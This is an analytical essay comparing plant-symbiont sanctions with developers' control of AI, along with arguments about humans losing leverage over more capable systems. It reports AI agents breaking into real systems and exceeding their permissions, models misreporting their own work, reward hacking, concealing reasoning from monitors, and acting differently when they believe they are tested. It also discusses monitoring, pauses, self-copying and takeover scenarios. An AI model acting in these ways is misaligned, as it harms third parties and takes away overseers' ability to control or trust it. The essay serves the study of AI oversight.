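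A symbiont gains little power from being able to choose among hosts unless it can also withhold a resource. The host must be unable to get that resource easily elsewhere, and the symbiont must be able to redirect it without losing much itself. Phosphorus meets both conditions when the soil is poor and the fungus has other roots to supply. When a plant already has plenty of phosphate, it tends to suppress the formation of new arbuscules, so a fungus has less leverage in rich soil. The nitrogen from a nodule is also valuable to the plant, but the bacteria have nowhere else to send it. Bacteria that carry HrrP and fix no nitrogen do withhold a resource, but they withhold it no matter how well the plant feeds them.

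Fast evolution helps symbionts evade and manipulate their hosts. Because *hrrP* sits on a plasmid that bacteria can pass to one another, a useful version could spread faster than a gene passed only from parent to daughter cell. But the gene is present in only about 13 per cent of *E. medicae* strains across Europe and North America, and Wendlandt and colleagues detected it in only 56 per cent of populations. They take this as a sign that it gives bacteria no strong advantage overall. A version that does well on one plant may do badly on the next, which slows its spread however fast the bacteria reproduce. Barrel medick's hundreds of NCR peptides may also slow it, since an enzyme that cuts a few of them leaves the others intact.

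Fast evolution can make a host's control less effective, but it does little to make the host give more. To get more, the symbiont needs both a choice of hosts and a resource it can withhold. Even the fungus has leverage only over individual plants, because it needs some plants to survive. In the example with ten roots, a single root that halves its carbon loses nearly half its phosphorus. If all ten halve their carbon together, each still receives the same share, 10 units, as long as the fungus can keep up the supply.

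## What sanctions people hold over AI systems now

AI developers are now in roughly the host plant's position. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, supply the computing power their models run on, decide which models to train further and which to release, and can withdraw any of this. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then adopted a rule that leans towards pausing its own systems when staff are unsure. Under the rule, described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), automated monitors alert staff to any likely breach of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

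The plants had power over their symbionts partly because they controlled the supply. They could also detect a shortfall and lost little by responding to it, since other nodules, figs or flowers could replace the ones they cut off. The symbionts had nowhere else to go. AI developers meet these conditions to varying degrees and, unlike the plants, can also change the AI system itself.

### Training changes the system itself

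A pea plant can feed a poor strain of bacteria less, but it can't turn that strain into a good one. It does change some bacteria into bacteroids, but these never reproduce, so the change ends with them. Training an AI model changes its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and every later copy of the model carries the change.

Developers can also return a model to an earlier state, which a legume cannot do with its bacteria. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earns a reward. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the model had begun writing notes to a "reviewer" on tasks that had none. It also kept adding caveats to its answers, which earned a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic went back to a version saved before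 the behaviour appeared, changed the training tasks and resumed training.

But training can also cause misbehaviour. To test this, Anthropic trained a model on 80 of its real training environments, automatically scored tasks that it chose because a model could earn the reward by cheating. In simulations, the resulting model took harmful actions to complete its tasks, including attacking simulated outside companies. The same model before this training misbehaved less, as did several of Anthropic's public models.

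Like the soybean experiment that kept one strain in air and in argon, this comparison varies the treatment and keeps the subject the same. It doesn't show how much harm a few flawed environments do among many sound ones, because all 80 of its environments were open to cheating. When Anthropic reviewed its actual training environments in April, it flagged over 10 per cent of them for problems ranging from rewards open to cheating to tasks that didn't work.

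Penalties can also teach a model to hide misbehaviour. Developers look for signs of misbehaviour in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. If training penalised suspicious reasoning, a model might learn to write innocent-looking reasoning while still misbehaving. For this reason, Anthropic tries not to train on the chain of thought, but it found this spring that a fraction of its training runs had done so by accident. When it added a new monitor to training in August, it modified the monitor to avoid rewarding evasion. Natural selection can also favour bacteria that evade a legume's control, but only if a suitable variant arises and spreads, whereas training could produce a similar result within a single model.

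### The pauses of 2026

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* that it had paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after staff saw failures that its pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI later restored limited access with new controls and, according to IT Brief New Zealand, has reported no serious circumvention of them since.

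The Hugging Face break-in led OpenAI to stop work more broadly. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, when, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), new safety and security requirements were in place. It also delayed parts of the development of Astra, a model that could find and exploit unknown software flaws without a person guiding each step, although Astra had played no part in the break-in. OpenAI released Astra in early September.

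OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again that month. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes the pause to a research model that had gained limited internet access. An earlier report, Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*, instead links it to agents that had exceeded their instructions on US government websites, and says OpenAI expected to need more pauses in future. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that training resumed on 1 October, which OpenAI said was 11 days after the pause began.

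During that pause OpenAI also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, who leads its work on safety systems, said the model did not meet the company's standard for staying within its limits and permissions. In tests it was also more prone to giving misleading accounts of what it had and hadn't done, according to Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026). OpenAI had designed the model to work more independently and to persist when it met an obstacle, and that persistence caused some of the trouble. When a yucca drops a flower, every moth egg inside dies, but OpenAI may still train the underlying model further and release a descendant.

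Anthropic reported on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during security tests. It paused external security testing of unreleased models and stopped using its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. By 31 August most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some environments still needed a manual review or a better monitor.

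On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage, in which a model learns from a large amount of data. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of security and alignment (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

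These cases can't show how often developers act when they should, because nobody hears about the pauses that companies ought to have made and didn't. The companies also chose which pauses to announce. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day that pretraining starts. The post still accepts that something in the schedule moved, because Anthropic had mentioned a delay in its October stock-market filing, where a false statement carries legal risk. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported in October that they had found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

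### Can developers see misbehaviour?

A nodule that cheats a pea plant delivers too little nitrogen, but an AI agent can misbehave and still complete its task. Anthropic attributed its July incidents partly to recklessness, a model's willingness to take harmful actions on the real internet to solve a narrow test exercise. A developer that checked only whether the exercise was solved would have had no reason to object. The yucca has the same problem with *T. cassandra*, the moth whose eggs damage no ovules.

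Developers therefore have to watch how a model works as well as what it delivers. OpenAI's new monitors run detectors over the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. Until this summer, OpenAI had monitored mainly the work it thought riskiest, rather than every run in which a model used tools. In its report on the break-in, OpenAI acknowledged that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Anthropic had usually reviewed only a sample of its evaluation records, after the fact. Its reviewers had also dismissed some correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms.

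Tests also give only a partial view. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the break-in and added decoys to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the task. GPT‑5.6 Sol, an earlier model, went for the decoys in 56 per cent of tests when run without its usual safeguards, and Astra in none. But Origo reports that Astra sometimes acted outside its assigned task in simulated tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. The results are compatible because the tests set up different situations, but a developer that relied on the decoy test alone would have judged Astra too favourably.

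A model that can recognise a test makes this harder, because it might behave well only while it believes someone is testing it. In the July incidents at Anthropic, models may have mistaken a real environment for a simulated one. They had been told that their surroundings were simulated, and Anthropic suspects that they interpreted evidence of the real internet to fit that belief. In both cases, the model's behaviour depends partly on whether it thinks the situation is real, so good conduct in a test is weaker evidence of good conduct elsewhere.

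Detection may get worse as models improve. When Astra came out, safety experts warned that its design could make future agents harder to monitor, according to Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*. On 30 November OpenAI said that models had become harder to monitor as they grew more capable, NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports. A week earlier its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed in an essay that developers agree not to exceed a common level of capability until they can monitor models better. He thought that before going further they might have to develop, among other things, an alternative to reading a model's reasoning, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). The essay announced no agreement between companies.

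### What holding back costs

An AI developer can lose a lot by holding back, unlike a yucca that drops a surplus flower. OpenAI estimates its monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the model activity it monitors, and says its new security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing power used to investigate the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

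Lost time may matter more than lost money. Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. In October he wrote that holding back an earlier model, Mythos, from February to June had probably used up "a significant chunk" of a several-month lead.

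The actual loss may be smaller than these figures. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) notes that smaller-scale research at Anthropic continues during the delay and will make up for some of it. Anthropic also released new models in September and November. Investors showed no sign of treating the delay as a serious loss. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning the delay made headlines, although a stock index was adding the company that day, which forces some funds to buy.

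In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Its new policy sets public goals on security and alignment that Anthropic says are not hard commitments, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic thus gave up a commitment in the economists' sense. It has paused work since then, but each pause was a new decision.

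A company that pauses alone faces the same problem as a yucca that sacrifices good seeds to discourage greedy moths. The company bears the whole delay, while everyone, including rivals that carried on, shares any gain in safety. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may have been easier for OpenAI because customers have little use for an agent that exceeds its permissions and misreports its work. OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to withhold it, much as a yucca gains by moving resources to better flowers. That reason would be much weaker for a model that served its customers well and harmed only outsiders.

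### What the systems still need from people

Today's AI models depend on people for computing power, electricity and the building of their successors, much as nodule bacteria depend on one plant for carbon. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that models can't yet create their next versions without human involvement, but might be able to in the near future. Anthropic will now wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model (one at the leading edge of capability) in research to make future models more capable. Work on safety, security and alignment is exempt. According to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026), Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, and the shorter wait reflects pressure from investors and competitors.

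It is unclear how fast this dependence is shrinking. UNN also reports a METR study that found Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Pachocki attributes OpenAI's faster progress in 2026 mostly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and less to automation, but he expects that AI could help find improvements in pretraining as early as 2027. The two assessments concern different companies, so both could be right.

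Developers are also starting to rely on their models to police other models. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models, and before it resumed training in October it used teams of agents to look for weaknesses in its defences. Legumes, by contrast, don't rely on one strain of bacteria to monitor another. If the monitoring models had the same faults as the models they monitored, the developer could lose its ability to detect misbehaviour without noticing.

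A developer can cut off a model only while nobody else can run it. If someone steals the weights, or the developer publishes them, other people can run the model on their own computers. The model is then more like a mycorrhizal fungus connected to many roots than a bacterium shut in a nodule, because losing one supplier no longer stops it. Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated computers to make the weights harder to steal.

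### Replacing one model with another

OpenAI could shelve GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it still had GPT-6 Astra, just as a plant can drop one fig and feed the rest. But neither company could do without AI models altogether, because selling access to them is its business. Yuccas depend on moths in a similar way, since they can't set seed without them.

Replacing a model also helps less if the alternatives have the same fault. After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their own models had also broken into real systems during testing, Axios reports. OpenAI and Anthropic have both pointed to their reinforcement learning environments as a source of the problem, according to Fortune (2026), so models trained in similar ways may well fail in similar ways. Developers that judged a new model only against their existing ones could tolerate a fault they all had, as peas tolerate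 poor strains that fill most of their nodules.

Developers are replaceable too, which weakens any one company's sanction. If a company refuses to release a system, customers can buy a similar one from another. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. Because that is far longer than the US lead over China, he thinks it probably needs an international agreement. Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first.

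### Who decides

A legume that loses nitrogen also controls the carbon, but the people harmed by AI are often not the people who control it. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. Those organisations could defend their own systems, complain or go to court, but they couldn't shut the agents down at the source.

Company managers decided on the pauses described above, and such pauses have so far been mostly voluntary. When OpenAI delayed Astra in August, a White House official said that the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that companies should give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, either by choice or because they have to, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

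Both companies have asked for laws that would change this. Amodei wants federal rules that would require testing by the government or licensed outsiders and let a regulator ban the release of a model that proved too dangerous. OpenAI has asked California to amend its AI safety law, SB 53, so that developers must monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training as well. In November, OpenAI said it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, a problem such rules would also address. It said its September pause had come at a "real competitive cost".

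The public has less direct control. Customers can stop paying, but they can't see what happens inside a developer's research systems, where many of this year's incidents began. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman wrote separately that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming. He called it a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot. One of those details is who would have the authority to enforce the limit on a company that disagreed.

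## Arguments about people as the weaker party beside AI

Companies can sanction their AI systems because they own the computers and can do without any particular model, but that may not last. If AI systems came to run power grids, supply chains and most office work, people might depend on the systems more than the systems or the companies using them depended on people. The evidence from roots, figs and flowers could then support three different expectations.

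If only the dominant partner can enforce cooperation, people who lose dominance to AI also lose that ability. They would be like the bacteria in a plant's root nodules, which can evade the plant's control but can't make it treat them better.

If the power to enforce cooperation instead comes from controlling a resource the other side needs, people could keep that power even beside more capable AI. A pea plant has no brain and evolves far more slowly than its bacteria, but it controls their carbon supply. Similarly, people who controlled chip factories or the electricity supply might be able to restrain AI systems that outperformed them at everything else.

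The comparison may also fail altogether. Natural selection shaped plants and rhizobia to leave descendants, whereas AI systems get their goals from training and design. An AI system might therefore harm people in situations where a symbiont would gain nothing by harming its partner, or leave them alone where a symbiont would exploit them.

The views based on dominance and on control agree more than they seem to. Dominance depends on control and replaceability, so an AI system wouldn't become dominant merely by being more capable. The views differ on whether a much more capable party would stay dependent on the weaker one. Bacteria in a nodule can't invent another source of carbon, but an AI system might design its own power stations or persuade people to hand over theirs.

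Host sanctions rarely appear in writing about AI. The main arguments about the weaker side's leverage come from economics, law and history, and arguments that use biology discuss symbiosis or natural selection more generally. Readers will therefore mostly have to judge for themselves how far the evidence from plants applies to AI.

### The threat of leaving, in numbers

The threat of leaving deters exploitation when

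g < p(v − r)

Here g is the stronger side's gain from exploiting people, p is the chance that people leave because of it, v is the value of the relationship to the stronger side, and r is the value of a replacement. The stronger side might be an AI system, or a company or government that relies on AI. The table uses made-up numbers, with g fixed at 5.

| Situation | p | v − r | Expected loss from exploiting people | Does exploitation pay? |
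|---|---|---|---|---|
| People are hard to replace and certain to leave | 1 | 20 | 20 | No |
| Machines can do nearly everything people did | 1 | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| People are hard to replace but can seldom leave | 0.2 | 20 | 4 | Yes |
| Both conditions worsen part of the way | 0.4 | 12 | 4.8 | Yes |

People might seldom be able to leave if, for example, they depended on AI for medicine or food. In the last row, the expected loss would still deter exploitation after either change alone, at 8 or 12, but both changes together bring it just below 5. People could therefore lose their leverage through several changes that each look harmless.

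The inequality has no term for ability, which supports the view that enforcement follows control. But ability can affect every term. A more capable system could build substitutes for people, which would raise r, or make leaving harder, which would lower p. It might also find more profitable ways to exploit people, which would raise g.

### Institutions that no longer need people

People could become less valuable to those with power over them without any AI system trying to seize control. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These institutions also need people to work, pay taxes and fight, so an institution that fails people badly enough eventually fails too. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason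 is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

Labour has received about 60 per cent of US national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. If AI did most of the work, wages would stop being the main way that money reaches households. People would lose spending power and bargaining power together. A state that got most of its revenue from taxing AI profits would have little reason to ensure that its citizens had a say.

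Competition adds to this effect, because a company that keeps people closely involved in its decisions may lose to one that doesn't. People and companies also have less reason to invest in skills they expect AI to replace, and the resulting shortage of skilled people makes that replacement more likely.

In Kulveit and colleagues' account, people could be just as cooperative as before and still lose their place. Legumes given fertiliser are a close parallel, if the institution is the plant, people are the rhizobia and AI is the fertiliser. Heavy fertiliser made barrel medick nodules fail even though the rhizobia in them had not cheated.

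Kulveit and colleagues themselves describe culture in biological terms. Ideas and practices spread from person to person, and some help their hosts while others exploit them, much like mutualists and parasites. A belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear along with them. This limit, a form of partner fidelity feedback, weakens if AI systems can also create ideas and pass them on. A harmful ideology could then spread even without enough people to sustain it.

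In the milder version of this outcome, people grow richer through shares, redistribution or a basic income, but have less and less influence over what the economy does. In the worse version, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford necessities.

*Why do we need social singularity* (2026) objects that accounts of this kind assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. But people would lose their leverage at different rates in different places. If wages collapsed while data centres still needed human builders and electricians, a strike or a change of government could stop the process. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion, which would make it harder for people to act together. That makes an interruption less likely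 but doesn't rule one out.

People might also keep control through ownership, since shareholders already receive income without working for the company. But ownership gives leverage only while courts and governments enforce it. If officials came to depend on AI systems more than on voters, shares might be worth little. As historical evidence, Kulveit and colleagues cite South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments needed an educated workforce and democracy followed about two generations later. This is consistent with their argument, but it doesn't show that democracy would fail once governments no longer needed educated workers.

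### Contracts with AI systems

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) considers AI systems that pursue their own goals, can plan strategically, and have a reasonable chance of winning a conflict with people. Under present law, such a system is a company's property. If its goals don't match the company's, the company has reason to shut it down or change its goals, and the system has reason to resist.

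They represent this as a game with made-up payoffs. If both sides leave each other alone, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up worse off than if neither had.

Salib and Goldstein argue that adding punishments wouldn't help, because a system that already expects its owner to shut it down has nothing more to lose. Similarly, if a legume cut off all its nodules regardless of how much nitrogen they supplied, the bacteria in them would gain nothing by fixing any.

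The proposed solution is to let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. A contract in which each side promised not to destroy the other would be useless, because if one side broke it, no court would be left to enforce it. But courts could enforce ordinary bargains. For example, people currently own all the computers, so an AI system might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use for its own goals. In the model, each such exchange is worth 3 to each side, and an attack ends the series. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has gained more from trade than the 5,000 it would get from a successful attack.

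Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the tendency to value later gains less than earlier ones, and say that including it would generally just mean more exchanges were needed. That is true only if the discounting is slight. If each exchange is worth a fraction d of the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − d), which exceeds the 5,000 payoff from attacking only when d is above 0.9994. With d at 0.999, trading for ever is worth only 3,000. The exact threshold means little because the payoffs are invented. But an AI system that expected people to run out of useful things to sell would also value later exchanges less, and might attack while trade was still going well.

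Even in the original version, peace isn't guaranteed, because if one side expects the other to attack, its best response is to attack too. Salib and Goldstein think granting AIs rights would help by signalling that people intend to cooperate.

They cite evidence that trade reduces conflict between people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. But in neither case could one side do everything the other does at lower cost, so both are weak evidence about people and highly capable AI.

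#### Peace on bad terms

A contract can prevent a war without giving the weaker side a good deal. In an example from Salib and Goldstein, a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side expects 40 per cent from fighting, so both prefer any settlement that gives each more than 40 per cent.

If the AI side instead had a 95 per cent chance of winning, it would expect 76 per cent from fighting and people would expect 4 per cent. A peaceful settlement would still be better for both, but people's share could be anywhere between 4 and 24 per cent, depending on bargaining power. Similarly, a bacterium in a nodule does better than it would without a plant, but this doesn't let it choose its terms.

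#### Selling the source of control

One objection is that an AI system with property rights could buy more computing power, weapons or political influence until it no longer needed peace. Salib and Goldstein reply that, without rights, systems of moderate power would attack anyway, so rights can only delay a conflict. The delay makes things worse if a system uses it to become so powerful that it would lose almost nothing by fighting and gain nothing from trade. To prevent this, they propose legal duties, including a ban on self-improvement without human oversight and a requirement to record how the system uses its computing power. Heavy penalties for breaking these duties could deter a system because it would now have property to lose.

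The reply depends on the claim that conflict is nearly certain without rights. Someone who expects developers to keep moderately capable systems under control would compare the proposal with continued control, not with war. On that view, selling computing time to AI systems gives up the resource that makes sanctions possible.

No individual seller would have much reason to hold back. Suppose a sale earns someone $1,000 and weakens humanity's position by $1 million in total. Spread over 8 billion people, that loss comes to about a hundredth of a cent each. The seller keeps the money and bears almost none of the loss, like a rhizobial strain that stops fixing nitrogen. People can therefore lose control of a resource even when nobody takes it by force, unless they have some way of restraining one another.

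Salib and Goldstein also suggest keeping the power to make an attack harmful to the attacker, for example through an emergency system that would cripple the production of advanced chips, which AI systems need far more than people do. A shutdown switch would also help, even if it didn't always work. With g at 5 and v − r at 20, it would deter exploitation if it worked more than one time in four, assuming an AI system couldn't find and disable it first.

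### Whether people would have anything to sell

Trade prevents conflict only while both sides have something to offer. Salib and Goldstein accept that AI systems will probably become better than people at every economically useful task. They argue that trade could continue anyway because of comparative advantage, which depends on what each side gives up to do a task.

In one example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour. An accountant takes an hour and charges $300. The lawyer still hires the accountant, because she can earn $500 in the half hour she saves. The economist Noah Smith has argued that people will keep well-paid jobs for the same reason, however capable AI becomes.

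The lawyer's time is limited, but an AI system can copy itself, so it is more likely to be limited by chips or energy. If chips are scarce, a system could gain by paying people to maintain its servers, since people don't need chips to live. If energy is scarce, people and the system both need it. Salib and Goldstein concede that the system would then have an incentive to take the energy supply and let people starve. They add that a very capable system might end the shortage by developing fusion power.

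#### How much people would earn

Even where trade is worthwhile, pay could fall below what a person needs to live. An AI system would pay no more for a job than it would give up by doing the job itself:

highest wage = chip time the job would take the system × value of that chip time

Suppose an AI system would need 10 hours on one chip to do a person's daily work, and could earn $30 an hour using the chip for something else. It would pay the person up to $300 a day. Now suppose better software cuts the time to six minutes, while the amount the chip could earn on other work rises to $300 an hour. The system would then pay at most $30 a day. If food and housing cost $40 a day, the person couldn't live on that wage, even though the system would still gain by hiring them for less than $30.

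Salib and Goldstein expect the gains from trade to grow, in general, as AI systems become more capable, because chip time becomes more valuable. In the example, chip time did become more valuable, but the time needed for the person's job fell faster. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* makes the related point that comparative advantage doesn't determine how the gains are shared. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith, argues that the simplifying assumptions behind such models may not hold in an economy full of AI.

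#### Taking instead of trading

The comparative advantage theorem compares trading with being left alone. It doesn't rule out that one side would do even better by killing the other and taking its property, as a contributor to *Comparative advantage and AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, points out. This is a serious objection to relying on comparative advantage alone, but it is less damaging to Salib and Goldstein, who also consider the resources a conflict would destroy and the risk of losing it. They accept, though, that these wouldn't restrain a party powerful enough to take what it wanted with little destruction or risk.

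One contributor to the same discussion says European colonists didn't trade much with Native Americans, and another calls that "wildly mistaken". If they did trade a lot, the example supports the objection even more strongly, because trade didn't stop the colonists from taking the land.

#### Why people don't trade with ants

People who expect powerful AI to ignore or destroy humanity sometimes say that we don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, replies that ants could do plenty of work worth paying for, such as cleaning pipes or chasing pests off crops. She estimates that a colony of a million ants eats about 2 kilograms of food a day, which might cost $3. The colony could probably clean the floor of a small cafeteria for $5 a day, much less than a human cleaner would charge.

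According to Grace, the main obstacle to trading with ants is that we can't tell them what we want or promise to pay them. AI systems can communicate with us, so the comparison fails. She also thinks that someone with no useful skills could still trade by agreeing to move out of the way, if moving them by force would use more of the other side's resources than making the deal.

Communication may matter less than she suggests. *Cordia nodosa* trades housing for ants' protection without language, because it can invest less in shoots that insects have damaged. Natural selection took a long time to establish that arrangement. Communication would allow new bargains to form much faster, but it wouldn't give either side anything to bargain with.

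Grace concedes that people may eventually be less useful to AI than ants would be to us if we could talk to them. Grace (2026), in *AI*, describes a change that could bring this about. She notes that useful thinking has basically come only from human brains, which made it expensive and slow to expand, and she calls AI the industrialisation of thinking. If thinking became cheap, people would lose much of the value they now bring to a trade.

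Being useful also doesn't guarantee good treatment. Grace's list of things ants can do includes farming, and leafcutter ants grow a fungus that they feed with leaves. The ants need the fungus, but the cultivated kinds no longer produce spores and depend on the ants to spread them. Kulveit and colleagues similarly compare people in their worst-case scenario with cattle on an industrial farm, which are fed and housed but have no influence over how the farm runs.

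### Many AI systems and many people

The partnership between plants and mycorrhizal fungi suggests a better outcome, since plants and fungi each have several partners and can give more to the better ones. If many AI systems competed for customers, people could leave a system that treated them badly and switch to another. Customers would have leverage even if every system were far more capable than any of them.

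Suppose ten AI systems compete for customers. Each gains 5 by exploiting a customer but loses 20 if that customer leaves. If only one system worsens its terms, perhaps eight in ten of its customers would switch to another. Its expected loss is then 16 per customer, so exploiting them leaves it worse off. If all ten worsen their terms together, customers can leave only by giving up AI. Perhaps one in five would, so each system's expected loss is 4 per customer, and exploiting them leaves it better off.

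Collusion would therefore remove the customers' outside option even if the number of systems stayed the same. Bacteria in separate nodules have no obvious way to collude against a plant, but AI systems could exchange messages, and copies of the same model might make the same choice without communicating.

Competition usually gives members of a cartel a reason to break it. If ten AI systems formed one, a system that offered better terms could win the customers of the other nine. Copies that all pursued the same goal would lack this reason, because each would benefit from the others' success. Ten copies of one model might therefore behave like a single supplier, while three systems with different goals and owners could give people a real choice. Salib and Goldstein oppose giving AI systems a right to reproduce partly for this reason. They think contracts and property rights might no longer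 give a system an incentive to keep the peace if it could easily coordinate with many copies of itself.

People can also act together, through strikes and boycotts. This raises p, and lowers r if the only replacements are other people. But a company that can replace striking workers with AI loses little, which is why Kulveit and colleagues expect unions to lose leverage. Competition between AI systems therefore protects people better as customers than as workers, and people who lose their wages soon stop being customers.

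The fungal market also depends on each side needing the other. A mycorrhizal fungus can't get its carbon from another fungus, whereas AI systems might eventually supply one another with chips, electricity and repairs. They could then have a thriving, competitive market of their own in which people had nothing to trade.

### Whether AI systems behave like evolved partners

The inequality assumes that the stronger side exploits people whenever it would benefit. This is reasonable for symbionts, because those that leave more offspring become more common. Training could instead produce an AI system that avoids harming people even when harming them would help it reach its other goals. People would then be safe without being able to punish it. Training could also give a system a goal it would accept losses to reach, and a threat that works on a moth or a bacterium might then fail.

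Legume sanctions affect how bacteria evolve only if plants impose them repeatedly. An AI system that can reason about consequences might respond to a threat that nobody has ever carried out, but it might also copy itself to other computers before doing anything that would bring a penalty. Deterrence could therefore be easier or harder when it works through planning instead of natural selection.

Some biologists think natural selection may come to act on AI systems directly. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide which systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. Today's developers are closer to breeders, which makes AI models more like crops than wild symbionts. In an ecosystem, systems that copied themselves successfully would become more common whether or not they served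 people, and comparisons with cheating bacteria would fit much better.

Boudry agreed in a commentary that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but thought Müller and colleagues had overstated how close it was. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered that even breeding could go wrong, because developers mostly have to judge complex systems by their behaviour and could miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to. They acknowledged that evolution hadn't produced this ability, so Boudry's point about the present largely stands. Their case for acting now rests mainly on how bad the worst outcome would be.

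Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction useful but say regulators need a measurable test for when a system has become able to evolve. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry's institute, reports that he and his co-authors want AI reproduction to stay under complete, centralised human control. Otherwise, Szathmáry warned, AI might "replace or at least dominate humans". A legume also sanctions its bacteria by limiting their reproduction.

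Selection can act on companies even if it never acts on AI systems. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, companies that keep people in charge lose out to companies that don't. An AI model with no drive to spread could still displace people, because the companies that used it to replace them would grow fastest. The difference between training and natural selection therefore weakens the comparison between AI models and cheating symbionts more than it weakens the argument about institutions that stop needing people.

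#### Tying the two sides' fortunes together

Another possibility is to make enforcement unnecessary by giving people and AI a shared fate, as cells and their mitochondria have. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, argues that people and AI devices could come to evolve as a unit. Society would require everyone to carry an AI device, and a child's device would receive a copy of the algorithms on the parents' devices. Person-device pairs that worked well together would leave more descendants, so selection would favour devices that helped their owners.

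Rainey illustrates the principle with two strains of bacteria that differ only in whether they glow red or green. Researchers grew mixtures of the two in 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they discarded half of the mixtures and used each of the others to start two new ones. When they chose the survivors at random, the faster-growing green strain had taken over every mixture after 35 rounds. When they kept the mixtures closest to an equal balance, this selection on the pair overcame the green strain's advantage, and both strains persisted.

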